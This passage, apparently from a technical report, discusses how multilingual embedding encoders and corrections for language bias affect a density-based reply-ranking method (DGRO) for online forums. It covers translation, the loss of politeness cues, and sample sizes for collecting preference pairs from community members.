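Here $M$ is the number of tokens in a batch, and the $h_i$ are their final-layer vectors. Setting $\lambda=1$ worked best. The penalty reduced crowding in every model. In Qwen3-8B, the mean cosine fell by 0.69, but the average score rose only from 25.2 with ordinary continued training to 25.3 with the penalty. Gemma 3 4B had the largest gain, from 25.9 to 26.3, and models with 3 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. If crowding were a major cause of poor performance, reducing it this much should have raised scores more. However, these models generate text, and the tests did not use distances between vectors.

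To handle mixed text, Zeng and colleagues added words to an English encoder's vocabulary. They gave each new Chinese word the average starting vector of its English translations, taken from a bilingual dictionary. The average score of e5-large-v2 on mixed English-Chinese queries rose from 35.3 to 43.5, recovering about two thirds of the loss from the original 47.2. This was slightly better than multilingual E5, which scored 42.8 on the same mixture. For Japanese, the method recovered about two fifths of the loss. A dictionary is a modest requirement for many languages, but a word that community members spell five ways in Latin letters would need five entries.

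### Translating into English first

A community could avoid the encoder's weak languages by translating every message into English, where the encoder works best, before embedding it. This approach can also handle code-switched messages without assigning each one a single language label. The main drawback is having to run a translation model on every message, which Jang and colleagues describe as a significant burden for large collections.

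The translations also have to be good. Only about one in seven of the 433,000 examples that passed Uemura and colleagues' looser filter also passed the stricter one they finally used. They could discard the rest, but a forum that discarded most of its Oromo messages would lose most of the record its members wanted to learn from.

Even an accurate translation loses information. Hindi has three words for "you", *tū*, *tum* and *āp*, which run from intimate or rude to respectful, and English has one. Two replies that differ only in this word can get the same translation, and therefore the same embedding and density. DGRO could not then learn that members accept one and delete the other. Translation also hides dialect and switches between languages. Averaging the embeddings of the original and the translation would keep some of this information, and blending in English did improve search in the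 experiments with Swahili and Amharic.

### Cues to a community's norms

Removing the language signal from an embedding could also remove politeness or formality, and how much is lost depends on the correction.

Centring is the safest correction. It moves all Hausa embeddings by the same amount, so the distance between a polite Hausa reply and a rude one stays the same until someone rescales the vectors, but it removes the average difference between languages. If Hausa replies are usually more formal than English ones, a reply of ordinary formality for Hausa will now lie near one of ordinary formality for English, which may well be what a bilingual forum wants.

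Deleting a direction can shrink differences within a language. If the direction that separates polite from rude replies is at 60 degrees to the deleted one, the squared distance between such replies falls by a quarter, because $\cos^2 60°=0.25$. If the two directions are the same, the difference disappears.

LangSAE Editing chose its features from web passages and Wikipedia text, which are mostly formal. In a language that marks politeness on its verbs, a feature for formal style could be active in nearly all of those passages. The method would then treat formality as part of the language and remove it, even though forum members often switch between formal and casual styles. This is speculation, but the published search scores can't rule it out, because a passage answers a question equally well in either style.

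The closest test used language models rather than encoders. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) found that methods for aligning a model's languages consistently improved the transfer of knowledge between them but made answers less suited to local cultures. Adjusting the activations at selected layers restored some, but not all, of what was lost, so alignment had suppressed some cultural knowledge without deleting it.

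A community can test its own encoder with a few dozen replies. Members write each reply in a polite and a rude form, and someone measures the ratio of the distance between the two forms to the distance between unrelated replies, before and after the correction. If the ratio falls sharply, the correction is removing something members care about.

### A check within one community

None of these scores shows whether density matches the preferences of a particular forum's members. Checking this requires preference pairs from those members, collected separately for each language, dialect or mixed style they use.

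Each pair should consist of two replies to a real post, written in the same variety as the post and produced the way DGRO would produce its candidates. At least three members who use that variety choose the better reply without seeing the densities. The accuracy for a variety is the share of pairs in which the higher-density reply is the one most members chose. Evaluators should also record how often members agree, since accuracy can be lower in one variety simply because its speakers disagree more.

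The number of pairs needed depends on how small a difference matters. Suppose density is right 70% of the time in one variety and 60% in another. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the standard approximation is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

pairs per variety. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% chance. With $p_1=0.7$ and $p_2=0.6$, this gives

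$$n=\frac{7.84\times(0.21+0.24)}{0.01}\approx 353.$$

| Accuracy in the two varieties | Pairs needed in each |
|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 |
| 70% and 55% | 160 |
| 70% and 60% | 350 |
| 70% and 65% | 1,370 |

Rating 350 pairs in each of two varieties, with three judges per pair, requires 2,100 judgments. A forum with a few hundred active members could manage that over some weeks, but one with 20 Hausa speakers probably couldn't.

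Using the same pairs in both varieties reduces the work. Bilingual members rewrite each post and its two replies in the other variety, then confirm that the same reply is still better. Only pairs where the density ranking is correct in one variety and wrong in the other contribute to the measured difference in accuracy. If the ranking is correct only in the first variety for 15% of pairs and only in the second for 5%, about 150 pairs are enough to detect the same 10-point difference. The rewrites may sound less natural than real messages, which could itself lower the ranking's accuracy.

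The same labelled pairs can show whether a correction helps. A community that tries five corrections and keeps the best will overestimate that correction's benefit if it measures the benefit on the pairs it used to choose. It should use half of the pairs to choose a correction and report the accuracy on the other half.

Smaller samples are still useful for some checks. About 100 pairs in one variety are enough to distinguish an accuracy of 64%, DGRO's average on the English subreddits, from guessing. With 50 pairs in each of two varieties, we could reliably detect only a very large gap in accuracy, such as 70% against 43%. But DGRO would do the most harm in that case, because it would train the model against what speakers of the second variety prefer.

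A very small community can measure the encoder's penalty on its variety without collecting any preferences. Members rewrite about 30 accepted replies from the standard variety into their own, and someone compares the densities of the two versions. Because each comparison gives a number, the test needs far fewer comparisons than it would with right-or-wrong answers. In the earlier dialect example, the penalty was 0.08 and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.15, so $(2.8\times0.15/0.08)^2\approx28$ rewritten replies would be enough to detect it. The members then decide whether the penalty is a mistake, which a group of 20 can do through discussion.
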